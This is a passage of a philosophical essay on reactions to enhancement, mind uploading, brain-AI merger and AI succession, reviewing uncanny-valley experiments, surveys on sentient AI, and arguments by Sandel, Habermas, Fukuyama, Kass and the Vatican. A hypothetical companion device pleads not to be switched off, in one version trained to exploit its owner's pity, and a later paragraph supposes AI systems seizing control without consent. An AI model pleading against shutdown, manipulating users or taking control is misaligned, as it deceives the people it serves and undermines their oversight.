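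Eriksson and colleagues estimated how strongly each description was associated with acceptability across the 40 personal uses of AI. Applied to the two kinds of human merger, their estimates predict a gap of about 1.6 points, close to the actual gap of 1.66. More than half of the predicted gap comes from the difference in benefit. Unnaturalness, the study's closest measure of repugnance, contributes only about 0.3 points. These calculations treat the descriptions people ticked as reasons for their ratings, but a person who already dislikes merger may tick every bad description on the list. When the researchers adjusted for this, the descriptions still accounted for nearly half of the variation in acceptability across the 100 uses, down from 91 per cent.

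People also accept brain implants more readily when the purpose is medical. In *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed*, Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues (2022) ran six experiments on implants that improve thinking and found that people approved of them more as treatments than as enhancements. Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, studied brain-computer interfaces, which link a person's neural activity to a device. In preliminary work, they had found that Germans were more willing to use an interface that restored a weak ability than one that maintained or improved a normal one. People were also less willing to use an interface that acted on thinking than one that helped with movement or the senses.

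Wehrle and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen, then tried to find out why. In one experiment, 1,142 Germans read about an interface whose ability and purpose varied from reader to reader. In another, 1,201 watched videos of a driver, either disabled or able-bodied, using an interface that adjusted to mental workload. In both, the interface's purpose affected how willing people were to use it themselves, but statistically it made no further difference among people who judged the interface equally moral. This fits the idea that people first form a moral view and then decide whether they want the device. But the researchers varied the device, not the moral view, so some people may have decided they didn't want it and then called it immoral.

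The reluctance to enhance thinking probably has to do with identity. In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin reported that healthy young people were much less willing to take a drug to enhance a trait they considered fundamental to who they are, such as ease in company, than one they considered less fundamental, such as memory. This fits Goldin's guess about brain links and suggests that "cognitive" is too broad a category, because people seem more reluctant to alter some mental traits than others.

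Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people see the cognitively enhanced as less human. To a critic of repugnance, this will resemble how dominant groups have talked about outsiders. But an enhanced person might really be less human in one sense, if she is becoming posthuman. The danger is in concluding that she therefore matters less, and participants can see her as less human without believing that.

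If these findings are right, a gradual merger that began as medical treatment would meet little resistance at first. Experience may also make later improvements easier to accept. For nearly every use of AI in Eriksson and colleagues' study, people with more experience of that use found it more acceptable, though they may have tried it because they already approved.

### What a correlation with a trait can show

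Laakasuo and colleagues say their results trace "prejudices" like Kass's to the sexual disgust system and intuitions about purity. The data don't settle whether those judgments are prejudices, which is the point in dispute. People with a keen sense of smell are more likely than others to report a gas leak. That would be true whether they were noticing leaks that others missed or repeatedly mistaking the drains for gas, and someone would have to inspect the pipe to find out which. Similarly, a correlation between sexual disgust and disapproval of uploading could mean that easily disgusted people are biased, or that other people are missing something.

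The correlations can still help explain people's reactions. The absence of a link with pathogen disgust counts against the idea that people treat the upload as a source of infection, and the link with afterlife beliefs makes it more likely that some objections rest on ideas about survival. The correlations also limit what anyone can infer from agreement. If science-fiction fans all approve of uploading, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people with varied tastes.

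A trait can also be a reason to discount the judgments it influences if it leads people to wrong answers on questions where the right answer is known. Some evidence suggests that disgust sensitivity does this, since it is associated with hostility to harmless groups. But the discount should be proportional to the trait's influence. Among the Finnish students, even moving from the lowest to the highest possible score on sexual disgust corresponded to a difference of only about one point in approval. Adjusting for that point would turn some mild disapproval into indifference but leave strong disapproval mostly unchanged.

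Purity differs from other predictors because it is itself a moral view. Pacifists are more likely than other people to oppose any particular war, but this doesn't show that their opposition is a bias. They are applying a principle, and anyone who disagrees has to argue with that principle. Someone who believes that bodies and souls should not be degraded, and who condemns the scientist for leaving his body on the floor, is doing much the same. Her questionnaire score predicts what she will say, but to show that she is mistaken, a critic would have to argue that leaving a body behind does not degrade the person who had it, or that such degradation is not wrong.

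## Unease at machines that seem to have minds

People who feel little disgust at artificial minds may still find them eerie. Psychologists first studied this reaction in people looking at lifelike robots and dolls, and some now think a machine's apparent feelings can be as unsettling as its appearance.

### The uncanny valley

In 1970 Masahiro Mori, a Japanese professor of robotics, proposed that people like robots, dolls and puppets more as they come to look more human, until the likeness is close but imperfect. Liking then drops sharply and people feel uneasy. It recovers only when the likeness is closer still. Mori called this drop the uncanny valley, after its shape on a graph. His example was shaking what seems to be a living hand and then realising that it is artificial. He also guessed that movement would make the effect stronger. Ratajczyk (2025) notes in *Perceiving Artificial Agents*,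 a doctoral thesis from Poznań, that Mori did no experiments. *Does the uncanny valley exist* points out that he also did not explain why nearly human things should seem eerie.

Some eeriness probably has nothing to do with minds. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, tested nine kinds of theory with 136 people. The results favoured the idea that things look eerie when the familiar arrangement of their parts is slightly off. Even a picture of a cat can look eerie in this way without the viewer thinking about the cat's mind.

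### A computer that feels hunger

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed that lifelike robots also unnerve people by seeming to have minds. Earlier research had found that people judge minds along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel and sense things such as pain, hunger and fear. Agency is the capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control. People credit adult humans with plenty of both but are especially reluctant to credit machines with experience. Gray and Wegner therefore expected a machine with experience to be more unnerving than one with agency.

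In the first experiment, 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a twelve-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot. Some saw its face, while others saw only the wiring and electrical parts at its back. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt. The average was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the back. People who saw the face also thought Kaspar more capable of pain and fear, though no more capable of planning. The unease was slight, and the experimenters knew which video each person was watching, which may have influenced the answers.

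In the second experiment, forty-five people read about a "Delta-Cray supercomputer" and were shown no face. Some read only that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, and their unease averaged 1.22. Others also read that it could plan ahead, control itself and act independently, and their average was 1.36, which is not reliably different. The rest read instead that it could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions", and their average was 3.27.

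People were uneasy about a man without feelings as well as a computer that had them. In the third experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man. Unease averaged 1.88 when he was described as normal, 1.98 when he was described as unable to plan or make goals, and 2.88 when he was described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear.

The samples were small, with about fifteen people reading each description, and the wording may have affected the results. Hunger and fear are unpleasant, and a hungry computer might want something, so a computer that enjoyed music might have bothered people less. Self-control, by contrast, is reassuring in a powerful machine. The man who cannot feel fear or pain also sounds rather like a psychopath, as Gray and Wegner recognise, so some of the unease about him may have been ordinary fear.

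The feeling computer's description changed people's beliefs about its mind more than the planning computer's did, but this difference can't account for the gap in unease. Each extra point of perceived experience went with about 0.6 points more unease, and each extra point of perceived agency with less than 0.1.

### The same conversation with different speakers

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) had 92 participants wear virtual-reality headsets and watch the same conversation between two digital characters, varying only what the participants believed about the source of the characters' behaviour. According to ZME Science's *The uncanny valley of the mind*, the characters complain about the heat, the woman says she is annoyed with a friend who is late, and the man sympathises. Some participants believed that humans controlled the characters, and others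 that computers did. Within each group, some believed that the characters were following a script and others that they were acting on their own.

Stein and Ohler showed all participants the same recording, but participants found it significantly eerier when they believed the characters were autonomous AIs. They did not rate these characters as looking less human or less attractive, so appearance can't explain the difference. The human-controlled characters also seemed eerier when their sympathy was scripted than when it was spontaneous.

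Later work partly supports these findings. *Mind reading machines* summarises several studies, including *The uncanny of mind in a machine* (2020), as showing that people accept machines with experience less readily than machines with agency and often find them eerier. In its own experiments, with 335 and 536 people, participants found robots that detected human thoughts eerier than robots that detected human emotions. A machine that reads minds need not have feelings, so experience cannot be the only machine ability that unsettles people.

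In *Matter Over Mind*, Ratajczyk and colleagues found that believing a character was controlled by an AI made no significant difference to how eerie people found it. In a virtual café, 116 people played a guessing game in Polish with a character that looked like either a robot or a human. They believed that its words came from either an AI or another participant, but a hidden experimenter was choosing recorded lines. The character occasionally mentioned feelings, such as being glad to have managed something. People did find the robot eerier than the human-looking character.

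Unlike in Stein and Ohler's experiment, participants took part in the conversation instead of watching it, and being glad about a guessing game is a much weaker display of feeling than comforting a friend. With 58 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result makes it doubtful that merely learning that a speaker is an AI unsettles people in general. People did, however, find a supposed AI more realistic when it looked like a robot and a supposed human player more realistic when the character looked human, and they liked the realistic characters more.

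### People who talk to machines every day

Gray and Wegner suggested in 2012 that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might be unnerving whatever it looked like. People now talk to such chatbots daily, and many use them for company. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) suggests that the lack of a face or body may help people feel socially connected to them, because nothing sets off the uncanny valley. *Noosemia* (2025) likewise separates the discomfort people feel at almost-human looks from their sense that a fluent chatbot has a mind. It attributes that sense to how well the chatbot talks and to people's inability to see how it does so.

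These proposals fit the popularity of chatbots, but that popularity doesn't show that people would be at ease with a machine they believed to be conscious. Most users may enjoy the conversation without believing that the chatbot feels anything. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults, in which the median respondent thought there was a 5 per cent chance that any AI system then had subjective experience. People who find chatbots unnerving may also stop using them.

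Many survey respondents are wary of AI that really can feel. Fifty-nine per cent of Dreksler and colleagues' public sample thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 14 per cent disagreed. Among 582 AI researchers, the figures were 46 and 25 per cent. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, found that 69 per cent of American adults in 2023 supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI capable of good and bad experiences. Opinion is less settled than that figure suggests, since only 31 per cent of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey a year later favoured a government ban and 41 per cent opposed one. Neither survey measured eeriness, and a person might support a ban because she fears the machines or because she doesn't want anyone to build something that can suffer.

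*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people that tried to separate these reactions. Participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience increased moral concern for AI more than autonomy did. Autonomy had the larger effect on how threatening AI seemed, while the effect of sentience on threat was inconsistent. Gray and Wegner found nearly the reverse for unease, which depended heavily on the capacity to feel and hardly at all on the capacity to plan. If both results are right, a machine can unnerve people without seeming especially dangerous, or seem dangerous without unnerving them.

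### Three explanations

Psychologists disagree about why machines that seem to have minds unnerve people. *Creepiness creeps in*, a study of how the uncanny valley develops in children, clearly states the view that the cause is a violated expectation. People expect machines to be inanimate and incapable of thought or feeling, so a machine that seems to feel doesn't fit their category for it. This view also explains why the unfeeling man is unnerving, since people expect humans to have feelings, and it can explain why Ratajczyk's participants preferred an AI that looked like a robot.

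It is hard to say why a machine that feels should violate expectations more than one that plans. Gray and Wegner asked 28 people how well words such as "hunger" and "self-control" described typical humans and typical computers. The gap between humans and computers was about the same for both kinds of word, so a computer with self-control should have been just as surprising. They answer that people have a deeper expectation about feelings that their explicit ratings don't reveal. This explanation would be circular if the unease were the only evidence for that expectation, but they also cite a timed sorting test in which people associated the human mind more strongly with feeling than with agency, which gives it some independent support.

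Stein and Ohler discuss a different possibility, that machines with emotions threaten human distinctiveness. People may be used to losing to computers at arithmetic but still think that only humans have empathy. On this view, people who care most about human uniqueness should be the most disturbed. Ratajczyk found some evidence of this in a study with four virtual characters ranging from obviously robotic to obviously human. People who believed more strongly in human uniqueness found the most uncanny character eerier, but this didn't hold for the other three. The theory doesn't explain as well why people were also unnerved by the man who can't feel pain or fear, since he doesn't threaten human distinctiveness.

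People could also be uneasy because they feel that their safety or control is threatened. That would explain why a robot that detects thoughts is eerier than one that detects emotions, since people may have more to hide in their thoughts. But if people are uneasy because they expect harm, a computer that plans and acts independently should worry them at least as much as one that feels hungry, and in Gray and Wegner's experiment it didn't. A defender of the theory could reply that people assume a computer that feels can also act independently. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as sentient increased its perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous increased its perceived sentience. Participants told that a computer feels fear may therefore have wondered what it would do to protect itself.

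Violated expectations seem to me too narrow to explain the public's wish for bans, but they fit the laboratory findings on eeriness best.

 Fear of losing control probably explains more of what people tell pollsters, and the evidence for a threat to human distinctiveness is thinner.

The three explanations also imply different outcomes as such machines become familiar. If the unease comes from a violated expectation, it should fade as people come to expect machines to have feelings. Gray and Wegner think familiarity is partly why planning computers no longer bother anyone, although a deeper expectation about feelings would take longer to change. If the unease comes from people feeling that their distinctiveness is under threat, exposure alone won't reduce it, and each new human trait in a machine could renew it until people find something else to be proud of. Unease about safety should decline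 over years without accidents and return after a serious one, even among people who have talked to machines all their lives.

Surveys so far do not show people becoming more at ease with AI. Anthis and colleagues surveyed separate national samples of Americans in 2021 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 respondents were more likely to see minds in AI, more concerned about its welfare and more threatened by it. This is weak evidence against the idea that familiarity quickly calms people. But two years is a short time, the news was full of warnings about AI, and people may feel more threatened by AI even as they find it less eerie.

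### A box that dreads the dark

Suppose a company sells a bedside companion to people who live alone. It is a plain grey box with a pleasant voice, and a widower has owned one for a year. One night, as he reaches to switch it off, the box says it dreads the dark and asks him to leave it on. His skin crawls, and he turns it off.

Suppose first that the box feels nothing. The company noticed that customers kept paying longer when their boxes sounded frightened, so its engineers trained every box to plead. The widower's unease then does him some good, because it makes him pull away from a device trained to exploit his pity. The wrong is the company's manipulation, which he could explain to a neighbour who didn't find the box creepy.

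Now suppose that the same box, with the same voice and words, really does dread the dark and has been frightened every night for a year. His unease now makes him pull away from something that needs his help. He may half believe that it is afraid and dislike that he would then have to leave it on, or at least stop treating it as an appliance.

He cannot tell from his unease which description is true. Both could be partly true, since a company might train a box to plead for commercial reasons and unknowingly build one that was afraid.

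The experiments give little reason to think that people feel uneasy because they sense a machine is faking feelings it lacks. Kaspar made people more uneasy when they could see its face than when they saw it from behind, though what the robot could feel was the same. Stein and Ohler's participants reacted differently to a single recording depending on what they believed about it. The supercomputer unnerved them most when they were told outright that it had feelings. They accepted this, rating its capacity for experience at 4.5 out of 5, so they had no need to suspect a trick. If the widower reacted as they did, proof that the box was really afraid would make him more uneasy. People who worry that AI successors might lack consciousness therefore can't cite this unease as evidence that people sense the lack.

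It is harder to say whether people are resisting the moral consequences. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration, and the median answer from the public was 67 per cent. By that standard, a widower who thought there was a one-in-five chance that his box was afraid could feel troubled by it and still believe he owed it nothing. But Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as sentient increased people's moral concern, which suggests that many people accept the moral consequences once they accept that a machine has feelings. They may be uneasy because they take the machine's claim seriously.

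Researchers could test this by varying who is responsible for the box. If the widower is uneasy about what he might owe the box, he should feel better once he learns that a nurse will look after it from now on. If he is uneasy because a machine isn't supposed to be afraid, the nurse should make no difference.

The schoolteacher's son is in a similar position when his mother telephones after her upload. If he thinks of the caller as a machine, her laughter may unnerve him because machines aren't supposed to be amused. If he thinks of her as his mother, he may suspect that there is no amusement behind the laughter, and that may unnerve him as the man without feelings unnerved Gray and Wegner's participants. He could go from one unease to the other during a single call without learning anything about her. If he reacted as people did to the supercomputer that could plan, a government run by machines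 that planned brilliantly and felt nothing might not seem eerie to him.

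## Giftedness, species ethics and human nature

Kass believed that at least part of the wisdom of repugnance can be stated as reasoned argument. Anyone can assess that part, including people who feel no repugnance at the thought of an upload. The best-known attempts to state it are by Kass, Michael Sandel, Jürgen Habermas and Francis Fukuyama. The Vatican has also recently applied an older account of human dignity to AI. The four writers were thinking mostly of genes and children, so their arguments fit some of the four futures better than others.

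### Sandel and the drive to mastery

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) begins by asking what could justify the unease that many people feel about genetic enhancement. He argues that the usual objections fail if enhancement is safe and available to everyone. Enhanced athletes would have no new kind of unfair advantage, because some athletes have always had better genes than others. Designing a child would not take away her freedom to choose her own traits, because no child has that freedom. Concern for children also could not explain people's unease about adults who enhance themselves.

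Sandel concludes that the trouble lies in the drive to mastery, the wish to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. People with this attitude forget that their powers are partly gifts and not wholly the result of their own efforts. His main example is parents, who learn what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden" by loving a child whose traits they did not pick. Sandel still approves of medicine, because healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish, and he thinks parents should help their children develop their talents.

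Sandel predicts three harms if enhancement becomes routine. Parents who could order a child's traits would no longer learn humility from having children. Responsibility would grow into a burden. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Solidarity would also weaken. People share the cost of health insurance because they don't know who will fall ill, and if genetic tests could predict this, the healthy would leave the pool. Sandel thinks the successful have a similar reason to share with others, since they owe their talents to luck. They would feel less obliged to share if they saw those talents as achievements.

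The prediction about responsibility is plausible. Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), a blog post on Sandel's book of the same name, points out that in most rich countries where abortion is legal, having a child with Down syndrome is now usually a choice, even if the parents only chose to skip the test. Other people may then start to hold the parents responsible.

The prediction about solidarity is weaker. A designed child would have earned her talents no more than other children have, since her parents picked them. Kurtulmuş (2018), in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, adds the philosopher Allen Buchanan's point that chance would still matter even if parents had perfect control over genes, because environment also shapes how a child turns out and two equally gifted people can have very different luck. John Danaher, a legal scholar,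 accepts that solidarity is valuable but warns against overestimating it.

In *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?* (2006), the philosopher Frances Kamm questions whether a desire for mastery could make enhancement wrong. Kurtulmuş reconstructs her objection as follows. Someone who wants mastery only as a means, say to spare her child an illness, values something besides her own will. Even if she wants mastery for its own sake, she may want other things too and still be glad of good things she did not plan. A person who wants nothing except mastery may also be doing nothing wrong. Kamm imagines a scientist who looks for a cure for congenital blindness purely to dominate nature. We might not admire him, but he is surely allowed to do the research.

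Sandel replied that he was worried about enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being", which endangers practices such as parenting and sport, and was not condemning anybody's motives. He added that people who alter themselves in order to compete are less free than they suppose, because they are changing themselves to fit the world when they could be changing the world. The blindness example doesn't count against this reply, but the reply depends on a forecast about what enhancement would do to a society's habits, and Sandel offers little evidence for it beyond the behaviour of pushy parents. Kurtulmuş also thinks that lost humility and lost solidarity are harms like any other, which people can weigh against the benefits.

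Kurtulmuş finds more in the remark about fitting the world, which he takes to be about identity. A person who would change anything about herself whenever it was convenient would have no settled self for the changes to benefit. This reading would fit Riis and colleagues' finding that people are reluctant to enhance traits they consider fundamental to themselves. However, it supports an objection only to some enhancements, and Sandel wanted an objection to the whole project. *Enhancement and human nature* (2009) argues that nobody should expect such a general objection, because "enhancement" covers too many different things.

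Critics of Sandel often object that nature gives us cancer as well as musical talent. *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life* defends him by distinguishing what is gifted from what is merely given. That answers the objection, but we still have to decide which of the given things are gifts. If we decide by asking which are good for us, an enhancement that is good for us looks harder to reject.

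### Habermas and the author of a life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to genetic design on behalf of the person it produces. His argument, in *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, part of his book *The Future of Human Nature*, depends on what he calls an ethics of the species, a shared picture of what kind of beings humans are. In Mary Varney Rorty's summary of that picture, each of us is the author of our own life, we meet others as persons of equal birth, and we want to live with them morally.

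1. People can treat one another as moral equals only if they share this picture.
2. They can share it partly because nobody chose the genes that anyone else started with.
3. A designed person would find somebody else's intentions built into her body. She could not have refused them, and she could never do the same to her designer.
4. She might therefore fail to see herself as the sole author of her life or as her designer's equal, and if design became common, the shared picture would break down.

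Habermas thinks dignity exists in relations between people who treat each other as equals, rather than as a trait each person has, which is why damage to those relations matters so much to him. He borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that the line between chance and choice is "the backbone of our morality". He would allow gene therapy against serious disease, since a doctor can assume that the future patient would agree to it.

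The obvious objection is that everyone's life has unchosen beginnings. Nobody chooses their genes, their mother tongue or their parents' religion. If a father starts his daughter on the violin at four, his plans have also shaped her body by the time she is ten.

Habermas can answer that nobody plans the genes a person gets by chance, so she has no designer to resent or look up to. Parents do plan a child's upbringing, but they work through words and example. The child can argue with them and eventually give up the violin, but she cannot argue with a gene. This reply is more convincing about chance than about upbringing. No one can give up having learned a first language, and an inherited talent for music doesn't force anyone to play. Genes and upbringing seem to differ in how easily people can resist them, but upbringing may not always be easier to resist.

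Van Camp (2014), in *How Liberal is (the Liberal Critique of) a Liberal Eugenics?*, contends that anyone who argues in this way dehumanises designed people in advance. A designed woman who read Habermas would learn that she might not be able to regard herself as an equal, and people who accepted his argument might treat her accordingly. Habermas could reply that he is only predicting how she will see herself, not denying that she is an equal. But then his third and fourth steps need evidence, and almost none exists. The nearest cases are the twin girls whose genes the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed in 2018 to have edited. They are still children, and he was trying to make them resistant to HIV, not to give them talents.

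*What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* (2024) reviews two decades of criticism and concludes that the argument from autonomy still holds promise. Habermas made a weaker claim than his critics sometimes suggest. He wrote that even if design would undermine people's picture of themselves, this would be a reason for "caution and moderation" but not a conclusive moral argument.

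### Fukuyama's Factor X

Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), is more worried about equality of rights. He thinks that if we ignore everything accidental about a person, such as her colour, class, looks and talents, something essential remains that entitles her to a minimum of respect. He calls this Factor X. It is the way reason, language, emotion and other traits come together in a whole human being, rather than any one of those traits. He thinks humans have equal rights because they all have Factor X, so equal rights would lose their foundation if engineers altered it in some people and not in others.

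Goldin notes that Fukuyama never discusses how to find out what Factor X consists of. A more basic problem is that biologists don't agree on where one species ends and another begins. Goldin suggests that a cyborg of the distant future might be linked to us by a series of small changes, as we are to our prehuman ancestors. Such beings might well call themselves human, and it is hard to say why our classification of living things should take priority over theirs.

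Buchanan also objects that cruelty and tribal hatred are as much a part of human nature as kindness, so we have no reason to keep a trait just because it is part of human nature. He adds that rights don't require a human essence, since they could rest on capacities such as the ability to act for reasons, which an enhanced person would presumably keep.

Fukuyama answers the first of these objections by saying that the good and bad parts of human nature are tied together. He argues that people who felt no jealousy would also feel no love, and that people without aggression couldn't defend themselves. He may be right about some of these ties, and anyone who wants to remove aggression from the species ought to find out beforehand. But this is advice about side effects, and an engineer who learned which traits depend on each other could follow it and still change a great deal. It doesn't show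 that rights depend on leaving the mixture of traits alone.

Goldin proposes replacing Factor X with basic human capabilities, which people could at least investigate. He draws on Nussbaum, who rejects Kass's trust in disgust but holds that some capabilities are basic to any human life, among them thought, emotion, play, attachment to others and planning one's own life. Goldin would forbid technologies that would destroy these capabilities and permit the rest. People would identify the capabilities by studying what different cultures value, so one person's disgust would not decide the matter. Goldin admits he has "no answer" to the problem that views about which capabilities are basic could change gradually as people adopted the technology, until a hive mind seemed human enough to those inside it.

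### Kass on bodies, death and begetting

In *Brave new biology*, Kass (2006) says his students object first to the rigid classes in Huxley's *Brave New World*, and then to its lack of freedom. He answers that conditioning has made every class equally content, and that free people could choose the same shallow life. He thinks the students are really reacting to degradation, and that modern people lack the words for it because they are used to discussing only safety, fairness and choice.

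Kass tries to put this disgust into words through an account of dignity. Immanuel Kant held that persons have dignity because they can reason and live under a moral law. Kass respects this view but thinks it leaves out the body. He says a Kantian could accept growing babies in machines, since that does no harm to the rational person inside. Kass wants to include the dignity of ordinary life, in which people are born to particular parents, fall in love, have children and die. He compares the body's needs to gravity, without which a dancer could not dance. People love deeply and attempt great things because they are needy and know they will die, he argues, so a technology that removed need and death would also remove what makes human lives admirable. He says that nothing "humanly fine" will come of pursuing bodily immortality.

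Kass's comparison with dancing can also be used against him. Dancers need some gravity, but nothing suggests that they need exactly as much as the Earth has. People now live far longer than their ancestors did and suffer much less toothache, and they don't seem to love less deeply. Kass would have to show that relief from need becomes degrading beyond some point, and that these technologies would take us past it. Goldin shares Kass's intuition about immortality but reports that Nussbaum does not. Nussbaum regards a longer life as very good as long as it remains recognisably human.

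Kass makes a separate argument from the distinction between begetting and making. He told the House subcommittee that a begotten child comes from what her parents are, while a designed child comes from what her designers intend. He argues that a maker always stands above his product, however excellent, so a designed child is not the equal of her designers. He insists that he isn't objecting to technique as such, or claiming that nature knows best.

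A carpenter has higher standing than a chair because the chair has no will or interests of its own. A designed child would have both, so Kass is mistaken if he means that she would really have lower standing than her designers. He might mean only that they would treat her as a product, and much of what he says about overbearing parents supports that reading. In that case he is predicting attitudes, as Sandel and Habermas do, and good parents could prove him wrong.

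A friend once asked Kass whether he would defend budding as natural and full of deep meaning if humans had always reproduced that way and an inventor offered them sex. Kass replied that the case is impossible because only sexual animals could have developed human longing and intelligence. That may be true, but the friend was asking whether Kass would find wisdom in any arrangement that happened to be traditional, and his reply doesn't answer that.

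### The Vatican on limits

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It presents human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, who has a body and lives in relation to others and to God, and it treats AI as a product of that intelligence, not another form of it. On this account, a person's worth comes from her creation in the image of God and not from what she can do, so a machine that outperformed her at everything would not diminish her worth.

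Pope Leo XIV went further in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which includes a section on transhumanism and posthumanism. Commbox's summary, *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, reports that he objects to both movements for understanding progress as overcoming human limits, whereas he regards limits as part of what a human being is. In a passage reproduced in Rahan Parish's *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he asks readers to accept these limits as "a natural and positive reality". He also wants people to reject the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern".

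The Church's view has an advantage over Fukuyama's because if worth depends on no capacity, nobody can lose it by being less intelligent than an upload or an AI, and the worth of people with severe disabilities is as secure as everyone else's. But the view persuades only those who accept the theology. It also makes it harder to say what is wrong with enhancement, since a dignity that nobody can lose would survive any implant. A Catholic can rightly answer that slavery violates a slave's dignity without destroying it. But everyone can see how slavery wrongs the slave, while a Catholic would still have to explain what is wrong with a memory implant.

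### Applying the arguments to the four futures

These arguments apply best to the genetic design of children. Habermas's argument applies much less to adults who enhance themselves, because they chose it, but Sandel's complaint about mastery applies as before. Neither argument tells us where enhancement becomes radical. Goldin discusses the philosopher Nicholas Agar's proposal that enhancement goes too far when it would make people reject the way they used to value things. Agar's example is the "pod people" of *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, who can do many things humans cannot but whose values are so alien that we could not want to become like them. Goldin objects that growing up and religious conversion also overturn people's values. Few atheists would look forward to a conversion that made their present lives seem empty, but it doesn't follow that conversion is a harm.

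The schoolteacher who uploads herself is an adult and designs nobody, so Habermas's argument does not apply to her without an extension. It could be extended to her life after uploading, when whoever controls the computer can copy her mind, pause it, or edit her temper while she is switched off. She might then find someone else's intentions in herself and be unable to refuse them, which is what Habermas feared for the designed child. On this reading, his concern is with being at another person's disposal, and genetic design is one way that can happen. The extension is reasonable, but it supports strong legal protection for uploads and gives no reason against uploading itself. Copying raises a further difficulty because each copy wakes into a life that someone else chose for it, even though it remembers being that person.

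It is unclear how Sandel's argument applies to the schoolteacher. Uploading to escape death looks like mastery at its most ambitious. But if she was dying, and the operation restored the memory and speech that illness was taking from her, it looks like healing, which Sandel says honours nature. Kass's objection applies to her most directly, because she has given up her body and perhaps her mortality. The Pope's view also supports an objection. According to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report from the American bishops' conference, he writes that human beings always transcend "any possible technical simulation". He was probably thinking more of data profiles than of Moravec's surgeon, but the sentence implies that a simulation of the schoolteacher would leave out something of her.

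Habermas's argument applies better to merger than to uploading. In Moravec's version of merger, the computer's messages come to feel like the person's own thoughts. If a company wrote the software, she could reasonably ask who was the author of her life, even though she signed the consent form. Goldin's test gives a similar result. He would prevent a hive mind, since its members could no longer make their own choices, but he sees no objection to a brain implant that treats aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. He notes that Elon Musk has described the ultimate goal of his implant company, Neuralink, as a symbiosis between humans and AI. Sandel's remark about fitting the world applies to someone who accepted an implant only to keep up with machines, because she would be changing herself to suit a world that other people had built.

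AI succession is the hardest case for all of these arguments. An AI has no given nature for its makers to spoil, so an argument from human nature gives no grounds for objecting on the AI's behalf. Habermas's argument might. If an AI were a person, its makers would have chosen its character more thoroughly than any parent could choose a child's, and it would have every reason to feel that it was not their equal. But they could not have made it without designing it.

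Otherwise, humans must be the ones wronged. Kass's principle that the maker stands above the product implies that rule by machines would reverse the proper order. Yet he thinks it dehumanising for parents to stand above a child they designed, so he can hardly treat the maker's superiority as worth protecting. Sandel's view again has conflicting implications. Building a superior mind seems like the height of the drive to mastery, but people who then hand the world over to a being they cannot predict or control are giving up mastery, and are about as open to the unbidden as anyone could be.

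The Pope's claim about the right to govern is the most useful here, and it doesn't depend on any theory of human nature. If AI systems took control without anyone's agreement because they were more capable, they would wrong people who were entitled to run their own affairs. Human conquerors have wronged people in the same way, so the claim explains why someone would resist AI rule, but not why machines in particular should disgust them.

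### Whether the reasons came after the feeling

All four writers may be describing what people dimly perceive when they recoil, or they may have started from the recoil and built the best case they could for it. Sandel openly starts from the unease, and he rejects each proposed reason for it when he finds that the unease would remain even if that objection were met. Michele Pridmore-Brown, reviewing Sandel's *The Case Against Perfection* in the *Times Literary Supplement*, wrote that he aims to give "gut-level qualms" a "coherent moral basis". Kass treats his students' revulsion at *Brave New World* in much the same way, setting aside inequality and coercion and asking what is left.

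This resembles the interviews about Julie and Mark, in which many people also kept condemning them after running out of reasons. Haidt inferred that the feeling had come first, whereas Sandel and Kass infer from the same kind of result that there must be a deeper reason. We can't tell who is right just from the fact that the condemnation persists.

A reason can be good even if someone finds it after forming the belief it supports. Mathematicians often believe a theorem for years before anybody proves it, and the proof is no weaker for coming later. But if Sandel chose giftedness because it matched his unease, the match is no evidence for his theory. Better evidence would come from cases he did not use to construct it.

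One sign that a writer is doing more than defending a gut feeling is that he applies his theory to practices most people don't find repugnant. Sandel concludes that heavily managed, high-pressure childhoods express the same fault as genetic design, though few people feel revulsion at private tutors. Kass's suspicion of IVF is a weaker example, because IVF seems to trouble him personally.

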